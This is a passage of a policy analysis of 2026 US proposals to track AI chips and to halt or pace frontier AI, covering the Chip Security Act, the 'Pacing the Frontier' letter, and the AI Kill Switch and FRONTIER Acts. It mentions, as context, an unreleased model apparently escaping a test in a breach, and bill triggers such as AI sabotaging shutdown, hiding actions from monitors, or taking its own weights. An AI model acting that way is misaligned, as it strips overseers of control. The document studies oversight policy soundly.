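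Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). FDD Action, a national-security group, had urged members to vote yes in its *Action Alert* (2026), also to stop smuggling. Republicans could say they were carrying out President Trump's policy, because his administration had recommended location verification in July 2025. By June 2026, 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats supported the bill, according to Legis1, a service that tracks legislation.

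The extent of the industry's opposition is harder to judge. Legis1 lists Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Google and the US Chamber of Commerce among the organisations engaged on the bill, alongside the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which had sponsored SB 1047. It concludes that the bill had avoided serious corporate opposition. But a list of lobbyists doesn't show which side they were on, and a July news item reposted in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) describes "significant opposition in the tech industry" to this bill and two related ones. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, the bill's leading Democrat, that the tracking was technically doable. If so, at least some of the industry's resistance was not about feasibility.

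Location checks therefore had opponents even without a kill switch. No one on the committee voted against the bill, although opponents may have secured some of its looser deadlines.

### Nvidia and the Chinese regulator

China objected to both tracking and shutdown. In the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. According to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, an online copy of a news report, the regulator claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

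Nvidia responded about a week later with a blog post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that its chips contained any of these features and urged American policymakers not to require them. Nvidia argued that a kill switch would help hackers and create a single point of failure in hardware that also runs hospital scanners and air-traffic systems. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip as a warning. This US government encryption chip from 1993 had a built-in way for officials to read messages, and researchers found serious flaws in it.

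Andreessen Horowitz had made the same security argument against SB 1047 a year earlier, but the argument is stronger against a licence-to-operate chip, because the chip must contain a mechanism that someone other than its owner controls. Anyone who stole the power to issue or refuse licences could disable many computers at once. Nvidia, however, was mostly attacking controls that act without the owner's knowledge. A licensing scheme that Congress debated and customers knew about would not be secret, but it would still have a single point of failure.

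Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because Chinese customers would hesitate to buy chips that the US government could turn off. The company was trying to reassure those customers and lobby Congress in the same post.

The post left room for tracking, at least as a voluntary service, by distinguishing hardware controls from optional software that the user manages, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. The same year, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a system that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips.

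### The push to use the defence bill

After the committee vote, the bill was still listed as in committee in early September 2026, according to PRIA's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters had meanwhile turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Huizenga had tried this before with a House amendment drafted in August 2025, but that year's defence bill disappointed supporters of chip controls. A different measure, the Gain AI Act, would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. It was dropped from the final text after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

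In July 2026 senators prepared to add three bills to their version of the defence bill. The Chip Security Act would track chips, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Match Act would push US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee.

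On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang admitted an affair, resigned on 12 November and got his job back 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board. Huang says he never believed the former executive was a spy, and Beijing calls the espionage allegations unfounded.

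Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat likely to replace him in January, now both supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill. John Thune, who leads the Senate Republicans, called new limits highly probable. The White House gave lawmakers technical help and wrote parts of the AI Overwatch Act, but it had not endorsed the three bills by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Opponents wanted Congress to leave chips out of the defence bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that leaving them out would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

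As of 3 December 2026, Congress was still considering the chip measures. That day Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He is not a neutral forecaster, because his group's lobbying arm worked on the Chip Security Act. In the same article, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution suggested that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending.

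### Nvidia moves towards location checks

Nvidia began making concessions before Congress acted. In early November it required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join its monitoring programme if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 17 November it set up a board committee on export controls and national security. On 30 November, the day before Huang faced nearly 12 hours of closed-door questioning in Congress, it said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* adds that Nvidia would continue inspecting chips at customers' sites.

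The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls Nvidia's new openness to government export limits a notable shift for a company that had long resisted them. The tracking is still limited. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, but by May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Nvidia has also not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

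Under heavy pressure, Nvidia conceded location checks and inspections, but none of the measures it announced would disable a chip. However, Congress wasn't asking for a kill switch by then, so Nvidia had no reason to offer one.

### How far the security argument goes

The security argument clearly won support for location checks. The March committee vote is better evidence of this than the November push, because it concerned the Chip Security Act alone and came seven months before the scandal. The defence-bill package mixes tracking with limits on sales, so a senator could support it mainly for the limits.

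The argument won much less support for standby hardware. The June 2026 text calls for evidence that exported chips are where they should be, which audits might be enough to provide. The bill could not have stopped a training run anywhere. At best, it would give the Commerce Department the part of MIRI's desired chip inventory that covers chips abroad, where American officials have the least power to search for them. A halt inside the United States would need other records, because the bill exempts chips there.

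The bill probably would have lost support if it had kept a path to disabling chips. The sponsors, who knew their colleagues and the industry, wrote the kill-switch clause eight months before the committee voted. But no committee ever voted on a version that required remote disabling, and the sponsors also weakened deadlines and hardware requirements, so the record doesn't show how many votes the bill would have lost over the kill switch alone. The sponsors may also have had technical doubts about remote disabling.

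Advocates of halt preparedness could accept location tracking now and ask for remote disabling later. They would then be asking many of the same legislators to reconsider a requirement that the bill expressly disclaimed. Mast and others voted for tracking to help the United States win the AI race, and a halt would also stop American developers.

The larger difficulty is that an international halt would require Chinese officials to accept some way of checking the chips in their own data centres. China's regulator treated location tracking as a security problem even before Congress had required it. Presenting the technology as a way to deny China chips helps legislation pass in Washington, but it also makes China less likely to accept the checks. Beijing might react differently to a system that also let China check chips in the United States, but the Chip Security Act doesn't offer one.

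## The July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow AI

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter made one request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It asked only for this preparation and not for a slowdown now, whereas the 2023 letter had tied preparation to a pause and SB 1047 had tied it to fines and liability.

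The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, they warned. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together.

The signatories did not say which tools they wanted, what should trigger their use or who would decide. The following week, AI Futures Project suggested four possibilities for the United States. The government could order a temporary stop to improving frontier models, for instance by making companies use all their computing to serve customers. It could set minimum shares of computing, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which would leave 5 percent for making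 models more capable. It could bar companies from doing AI research with any model less than about nine months old. Or it could have outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe and cap that risk at, say, 1 percent a month. Signatories could have had any of these in mind, or none.

### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The total had passed 1,200 by 29 July and was 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), who noticed OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever among the names.

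The most prominent signatory was Dario Amodei, who had not signed in 2023. Four of his Anthropic co-founders also signed. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Some employees of Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed too, according to *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* in The Indian Express. Mowshowitz thought the absence of Musk's company, xAI, was conspicuous.

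He also reproduces a tally by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Together that is about 4 percent of the three companies' staff. The low share is weak evidence of how the rest felt, because the letter had been public for only a few hours and the headcounts presumably include sales and office staff. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

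OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios, so the letter was not a staff protest against the company. Meta declined to comment, Gold reported for CNN in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). On the day Zhao signed, his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

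### An option for some, a slowdown for others

Many signatories said they had asked only for the option to slow AI. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. In a remark included in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a second round-up of the debate, Ball later said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any attempt to pause forever.

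Some signatories had doubts about pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google called it extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive.

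Others already wanted to slow down. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared automated AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". An OpenAI employee who signed under his pseudonym, roon, said he would press a magic button that day to bring about a global slowdown, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, thought people might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Drake Thomas of Anthropic estimated a roughly 40 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse.

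Nobody knows how many signatories belong in each group. The website carried 76 personal comments when it had 1,171 names. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that the many signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". But the comments show that the same request attracted both people who would oppose a pause and people who would welcome an immediate slowdown, as its supporters had hoped.

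### What had changed since 2023

Very few of the people who signed the 2023 letter had a frontier model to stop training. The 2026 letter was open only to employees of frontier companies, so it was bound to have fewer signatures and more insiders. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show which request was more popular. Amodei's signature is more informative, because he could have signed either letter.

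Circumstances had also changed since 2023. Axios lists events from the months before the letter. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, the company published an essay about AI that builds its successors. The Hugging Face disclosure followed, and Altman said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". These events gave people who thought a pause was premature in 2023 new reasons to reconsider.

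The comments from Sawyer and McCoy are better evidence that the wording mattered. McCoy called this the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked for something the companies couldn't do by themselves. Both seem very unlikely to have signed a demand to stop training, even after the summer's incidents. Their comments show that some people who signed a letter asking only for the tools would not have signed one asking for a pause, though nobody can say how many.

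### Anthropic's June essay and the headlines

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* had already shown how easily a request for an option can be mistaken for a call to stop. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described the company's progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can design and develop its own successor without people. They said Anthropic had not reached that point and might never reach it.

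Their evidence came largely from inside the company. Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Claude's judgement was less impressive. When researchers had taken a wrong turn, a Claude model acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's next step to theirs in 64 percent of cases, but the models did better only about 20 percent of the time when the researcher's choice was good.

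Favaro and Clark concluded that everyone would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They said a pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, with each able to check the others. Someone would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. They warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that the world took decades to build the systems that verify arms treaties.

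Many journalists reported Anthropic's essay as a call for a pause. Fortune's headline described Anthropic as urging "a global pause on development", though the article itself, Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), explained the conditions. Isidore's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026), for CNN, described the company as calling for a "global freeze". *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, treated the essay as a "pause initiative". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* was closer to the text, reporting that Anthropic had told companies to be ready to slow down.

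ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, also complained about the headlines. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, it accused the company of deliberate vagueness, which let worried readers hear caution while investors heard progress. When CNN asked Clark whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause, he began by saying that the company had built powerful technology and was "going to keep building it". ControlAI saw the same vagueness in a post by Altman and Pachocki the following week, which mentioned slowing frontier development "when needed".

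The July letter avoided the word "pause". Several outlets reported the letter accurately, but CNN told its audience that AI employees were calling for a slowdown. Advocates can't count on headline writers to keep their milder wording.

### A pause by stealth

The suspicion that preparation is a pause in disguise also began with the June essay. In *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), the Internet Governance Project, a group of internet-policy researchers, treated the requested option as the 2023 pause with better arguments. They thought that rival governments would never let one another inspect their software and hardware, and that nobody could enforce a pause on a powerful country that broke it. They argued that a pause that did work would mean "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. They allowed that research on verification might be useful, but thought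 the hard part is getting rivals to commit to it.

Ball replied that the letter was not a second attempt at a pause. As The AI Daily Brief summarises his argument, a forecaster who sees a 50 percent chance of a storm doesn't have to prove it will come before people prepare. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared AI to a car already going 65 miles an hour. In his analogy, pausing means braking, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

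These replies show that many signatories were sincere, but they don't settle what other people would do with the tools. Lieu connected the letter to his kill switch bill. In August, Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that their own scientists had asked for "a pause button", and then demanded that they pause immediately. The first tool on AI Futures Project's list was a mandatory temporary pause, which it thought the US government could impose with almost no preparation. None of this was secret, so "stealth" is the wrong word, but a demand to pause did follow the request for tools the next month, as an opponent might have expected.

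### What an opponent expects to pay

An opponent's expected cost can be written as

E = C + p × H

where C is what preparation costs the opponent, p is the chance that somebody uses the switch, and H is what a halt would cost. With a pause now, p is 1. Preparation looks cheaper because p is lower, so the argument about stealth is largely an argument about p.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing for a halt costs an AI company 2 units and a halt would cost it another 100. A pause now would cost it 102, because a pause needs much the same machinery. Suppose also that there is a one in five chance that AI becomes dangerous enough to justify a halt. Officials would order a halt 90 percent of the time if it does, and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't, by mistake or for political reasons. The overall chance of a halt is then 26 percent, and the company's expected cost, including preparation,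 is 28. That is much less than 102, but still enough to make it worth paying lobbyists to oppose preparation.

An advocate might reassure the company by promising that nobody could order a halt without both a vote in Congress and China's consent. The table compares the possible effects of this promise with those of a rule that prevents only mistaken halts.

| Rule for using the switch | Used if the danger is real | Used if it isn't | Overall chance of use | Expected cost |
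|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide | 90% | 10% | 26% | 28 |
| Better protection against mistakes | 90% | 1% | 18.8% | 20.8 |
| Congress and China must agree | 30% | 1% | 6.8% | 8.8 |

Of the assurances, the promise calms this opponent most and makes the switch least useful. It cuts the company's expected cost by more than two-thirds, but the switch goes unused in seven out of ten real emergencies. Preventing mistakes accounts for 7.2 units of the saving, and the other 12 come entirely from emergencies in which nobody orders a halt.

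The trade-off is sometimes milder. A company that thinks AI will never become dangerous enough to justify a halt expects every halt to be a mistake. Its expected loss falls from 12 to 3 under either of the stricter rules, so advocates could satisfy it with good protection against mistakes, without weakening the switch. That requires a test of danger that both sides trust. Anthropic's trouble with its biological-weapons threshold suggests that such tests may be ambiguous when they matter most. In that case, a rule that demands stronger proof will miss more real emergencies. A company that does believe in the danger should not count a halt in a real emergency as a pure loss, because the catastrophe would harm it too.

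Opponents also have to consider what happens if nobody prepares. Sawyer signed because he feared a panicked response. If an improvised halt had a 10 percent chance of happening and would cost the company 150, doing nothing would have an expected cost of 15, compared with 8.8 under the strictest rule. Opponents can answer that building the switch makes a halt likely, but nobody has measured either effect.

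Lowering p won't win over everyone. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a forum essay, drew criticism from someone who wanted time to prepare before a pause. The essayist replied that a delay would change nothing, because too few countries would join even then, and governments would either pause with too small a coalition or give up.

### Temporary halts that became permanent

The formula also treats H as fixed, but in the 2023 debate on pausing AI, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of MIRI's research agenda) argued that a halt intended to be temporary might never end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent exit. A 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty ban five years later. Barnett also gave counterexamples, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which scientists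 soon lifted.

He thought AI was more likely to follow the German pattern. If people fear that an AI might hide its intentions, there may be no way to prove that a new system is safe, and so no obvious moment to resume. He shared Hassabis's worry that chips would keep improving during a halt, making it more frightening to end the longer it lasted. Barnett gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten extra years, with no fixed end date.

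If he is right, opponents have reason to fear even a switch that is unlikely to be used. In another invented example, a temporary halt costs the company 100, a permanent one costs 1,000, and one halt in four becomes permanent, so H is 325. Under the strictest rule in the table, the company's expected cost then rises from 8.8 to about 24, nearly what it was when officials could decide alone.

A believable end date might therefore calm opponents more than another veto over starting the halt, without making the halt harder to start in an emergency. Making the date believable is difficult, since Germany's suspension also had one. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause must specify what lifts it, but the July letter doesn't mention this.

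### Regulatory capture

The technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous that the two leading AI companies wanted the government to seek global limits on the whole sector. On this view, established companies were using safety as a pretext to hold back competitors. The investor Suhail Doshi wanted the government to regulate only laboratories that shipped unsafe models. Trump's adviser David Sacks had previously accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture agenda". The June essay appeared days after Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing.

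In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), a software developer who signed the letter replied that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He suspected that some people preferred to look for hidden motives because they found it disturbing to think that the signatories meant it. In August, Amodei answered a similar charge by saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

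Sincere people can still support a rule that helps their employer, so the rule's design matters more than its supporters' motives. The letter could lead to rules that hurt the leading AI companies or rules that help them. A cap on the abilities of the most advanced models would hurt them because everyone else could catch up to the cap. Expensive audits for anyone who wanted to train a large model would help them because they can afford the audits.

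### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, complained, "It is their company. They could just stop." Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, had made a similar argument against Anthropic in June, and Willison reproduced it. Howard argued that if the laboratory with the best model didn't use it for frontier research but let everyone else use it, the frontier would by definition stop moving. He didn't want a slowdown himself, but thought a company that did could start this way.

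Favaro and Clark had already written in their essay that a company can pause alone whenever it likes, but that this mostly changes who is in front. If competitors instead agree among themselves to slow down, they may break antitrust law. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggested a formal agreement under the Defense Production Act, with narrow exemptions that would let companies share safety practices and coordinate delays.

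Sinofsky's complaint is unfair to most of the signatories, who can't stop their companies by themselves, but fairer to Amodei and the other founders. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought the situation had become so dangerous that nobody should do research to make frontier models more capable. He said the decision to stop wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, because each person or company that stopped would make stopping easier for the next. Mowshowitz wasn't ready to agree, but said he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

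The companies could also have done a good deal without stopping. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation wrote that, as far as he knew, about 20 of the more than 1,000 people at OpenAI were working on how to align and control AI that improves itself. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, signed the letter but wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. A company that had already published its own draft conditions for slowing down would have been much harder to accuse of bad faith.

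### A global gatekeeper

Thierer objected more deeply to the international part of the request, because he feared that the United States would hand control of its AI industry to a global body that could not restrain China. Others called this international tyranny, an objection that Matthew Barnett had argued in the most detail in 2023. He estimated that the computing needed to train a human-level AI might eventually cost only about $1 million, so governments could sustain an indefinite halt only by watching nearly everyone, perhaps through a world government.

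Hammond replied that liberalism began when people accepted a common authority to stop them killing one another. He thought an uncontrolled race could destroy liberal society just as thoroughly, by concentrating power or spreading weapons of mass destruction. He had in mind an industry consortium in the United States, much smaller than a world government, and left China for later. Ball thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

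O'Callahan observed that China's leading AI companies publish their models, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. That makes it easier in one respect for Americans to trust the Chinese than the reverse. However, published models wouldn't reveal a secret training run, so both sides would still need inspections.

Hammond's reply works well against the fear of a short, narrow slowdown, but it does less to answer Barnett, who worried about a halt lasting decades while training gets cheaper. The letter's supporters could limit that danger by specifying a short halt of only the largest training runs, but then they would be promising a weaker way to halt AI.

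### Too soft

Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the letter understated the danger. In a clause-by-clause review, he called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but still far from candid. The letter opens by saying that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed", and Soares compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, and who tell the public that better commutes are not guaranteed. He doubted that "security measures" and "oversight" would achieve much against superintelligent machines. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

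Mowshowitz preferred that sentence too, but thought that the letter would have lost a lot of signatures if it had used the word "stop". He defended the vague description of the risks for the same reason, and read the reference to existing government work on monitoring new models as a pitch to the White House. Soares accepted that letters usually need some hedging to get signatures, and was glad that this one existed.

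Both men thought a plainer letter would have had fewer signatures, which is some support for the view that preparing for a halt is an easier request than pausing now. But if Mowshowitz is right about the word "stop", many signatories were unwilling to ask openly for the ability to stop, even as an option. MIRI's off switch is that ability, so their signatures don't show support for it.

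## The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Five days before employees of AI companies asked for tools to slow AI down, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the government stop some AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, is mostly about turning off systems already in use. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would also let the government suspend work on a model under development. The House had not voted on either bill by early December 2026.

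### Turning off a system in use

Like California's SB 1047, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make companies keep the ability to shut down their models, but it would also let the federal government order a shutdown. The bill would cover any company that runs an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, offers the system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would exempt companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

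A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off all its users or a single suspicious account, and shut it down completely. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Some critics of SB 1047 complained that a shutdown might suddenly take away a model other businesses depended on, and the milder measures would reduce that risk.

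DHS could issue an order only after a "covered incident". Four kinds of event would count:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it or could shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
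- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The minimums for deaths and damage apply only to unintended conduct. A system that hid one action from a monitoring program would qualify even if it harmed nobody, though DHS would have to keep its response proportionate.

The secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would decide whether an incident had happened. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but wouldn't need their consent. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within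 60 days.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that only just met the revenue test could owe a year's revenue from the system after defying an order for 25 days.

### Two incidents that the bill may miss

Congressman Ted Lieu claimed in a press release published with the bill that it addresses the problems behind two events of that summer, the breach at Hugging Face and the Commerce Department's shutdown of Anthropic's newest models. The bill's text doesn't fit either event very well.

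The bill covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.) The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast points out, so the bill may not have applied to it.

DHS could argue otherwise. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and an escaped agent is no longer in one. The requirement to offer a system to others is part of the definition of a covered company, not of a covered system, so DHS might also claim power over every large system at a company that sells one. A company facing a shutdown would contest both arguments. Congress could settle them in advance by adding a sentence or two to the bill.

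The Anthropic case probably falls even further outside DHS's power. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Discovering that people could misuse a model isn't one of the four incidents, so DHS would probably have had to wait until the model did serious damage.

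Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill, DHS would consider requiring companies to prepare for such risks, but it could order a shutdown only after determining that an incident "has occurred". The bill also doesn't restrict training, so a company could train a successor to a model that DHS had taken away from users.

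The bill may fit the breach poorly because it was drafted before OpenAI disclosed its role. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The breach probably affected the bill's timing and the case made for it more than its contents.

### Suspending development

The power in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closer to a halt. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and the order could apply to a developer of any size.

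A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might help someone build a biological or cyber weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. The government could act before any of this happened. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, that definition requires the risk to exist now but allows the disaster to be some way off, although a court might expect more urgency.

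The secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time. It could then request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Courts could block a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, but the order would lapse after 45 days at most.

To go further, the secretary would have to make a written finding before issuing a final order, which would last 90 days. A federal court in Washington could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. Stopping work on one model for six months, the length of the pause requested in 2023, would take a provisional order, a final order and at least one renewal. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation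 per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the company met them. This partly addresses the fear that a temporary halt would become permanent. The secretary could still keep renewing the order, but would have to explain in writing every 90 days why the danger remained.

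The government would also have a better chance of hearing about a danger in time under the FRONTIER Act. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation with access to their unredacted records. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. Under the Kill Switch Act, DHS would depend much more on companies to report their own incidents, which they would have 15 days to do.

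Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this kind of outside verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted the government to have more ways to act early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

The emergency power still falls well short of a national halt. Each order would have to name a developer and one or more of its models, so stopping frontier training nationwide would require findings against every company doing it. A company might also argue that a new model isn't covered until its training has passed 10²⁶ operations, because the bill refers to a model that "was trained" with that much computing.

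A less obvious clause could make a national halt harder. It would make the emergency section the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it did against Anthropic. A president who wanted to halt all frontier training because a catastrophe was imminent would have to act against one developer at a time or ask Congress for a new law. The president could still use other powers on other grounds. The clause also gives AI companies a reason to like a bill that could suspend their work, because it replaces an unpredictable power with one that has hearings and deadlines.

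The table applies both texts to six situations. No agency or court has interpreted either bill, so some of the answers are guesses.

| Situation | Could DHS act under the AI Kill Switch Act? | Could Commerce act under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A model on sale hides its actions from monitoring | Yes | If catastrophic risk is imminent |
| An unreleased model escapes from a company's test | Doubtful | If catastrophic risk is imminent |
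| Outsiders get around a model's safeguards but harm nobody | Probably not | If catastrophic risk is imminent |
| One company is developing a dangerous new model | No | If catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Several companies are training frontier models | No | Only with a finding against each company |
| Strangers run downloaded copies of a model | No | Probably not |

### Brakes that let cars go faster

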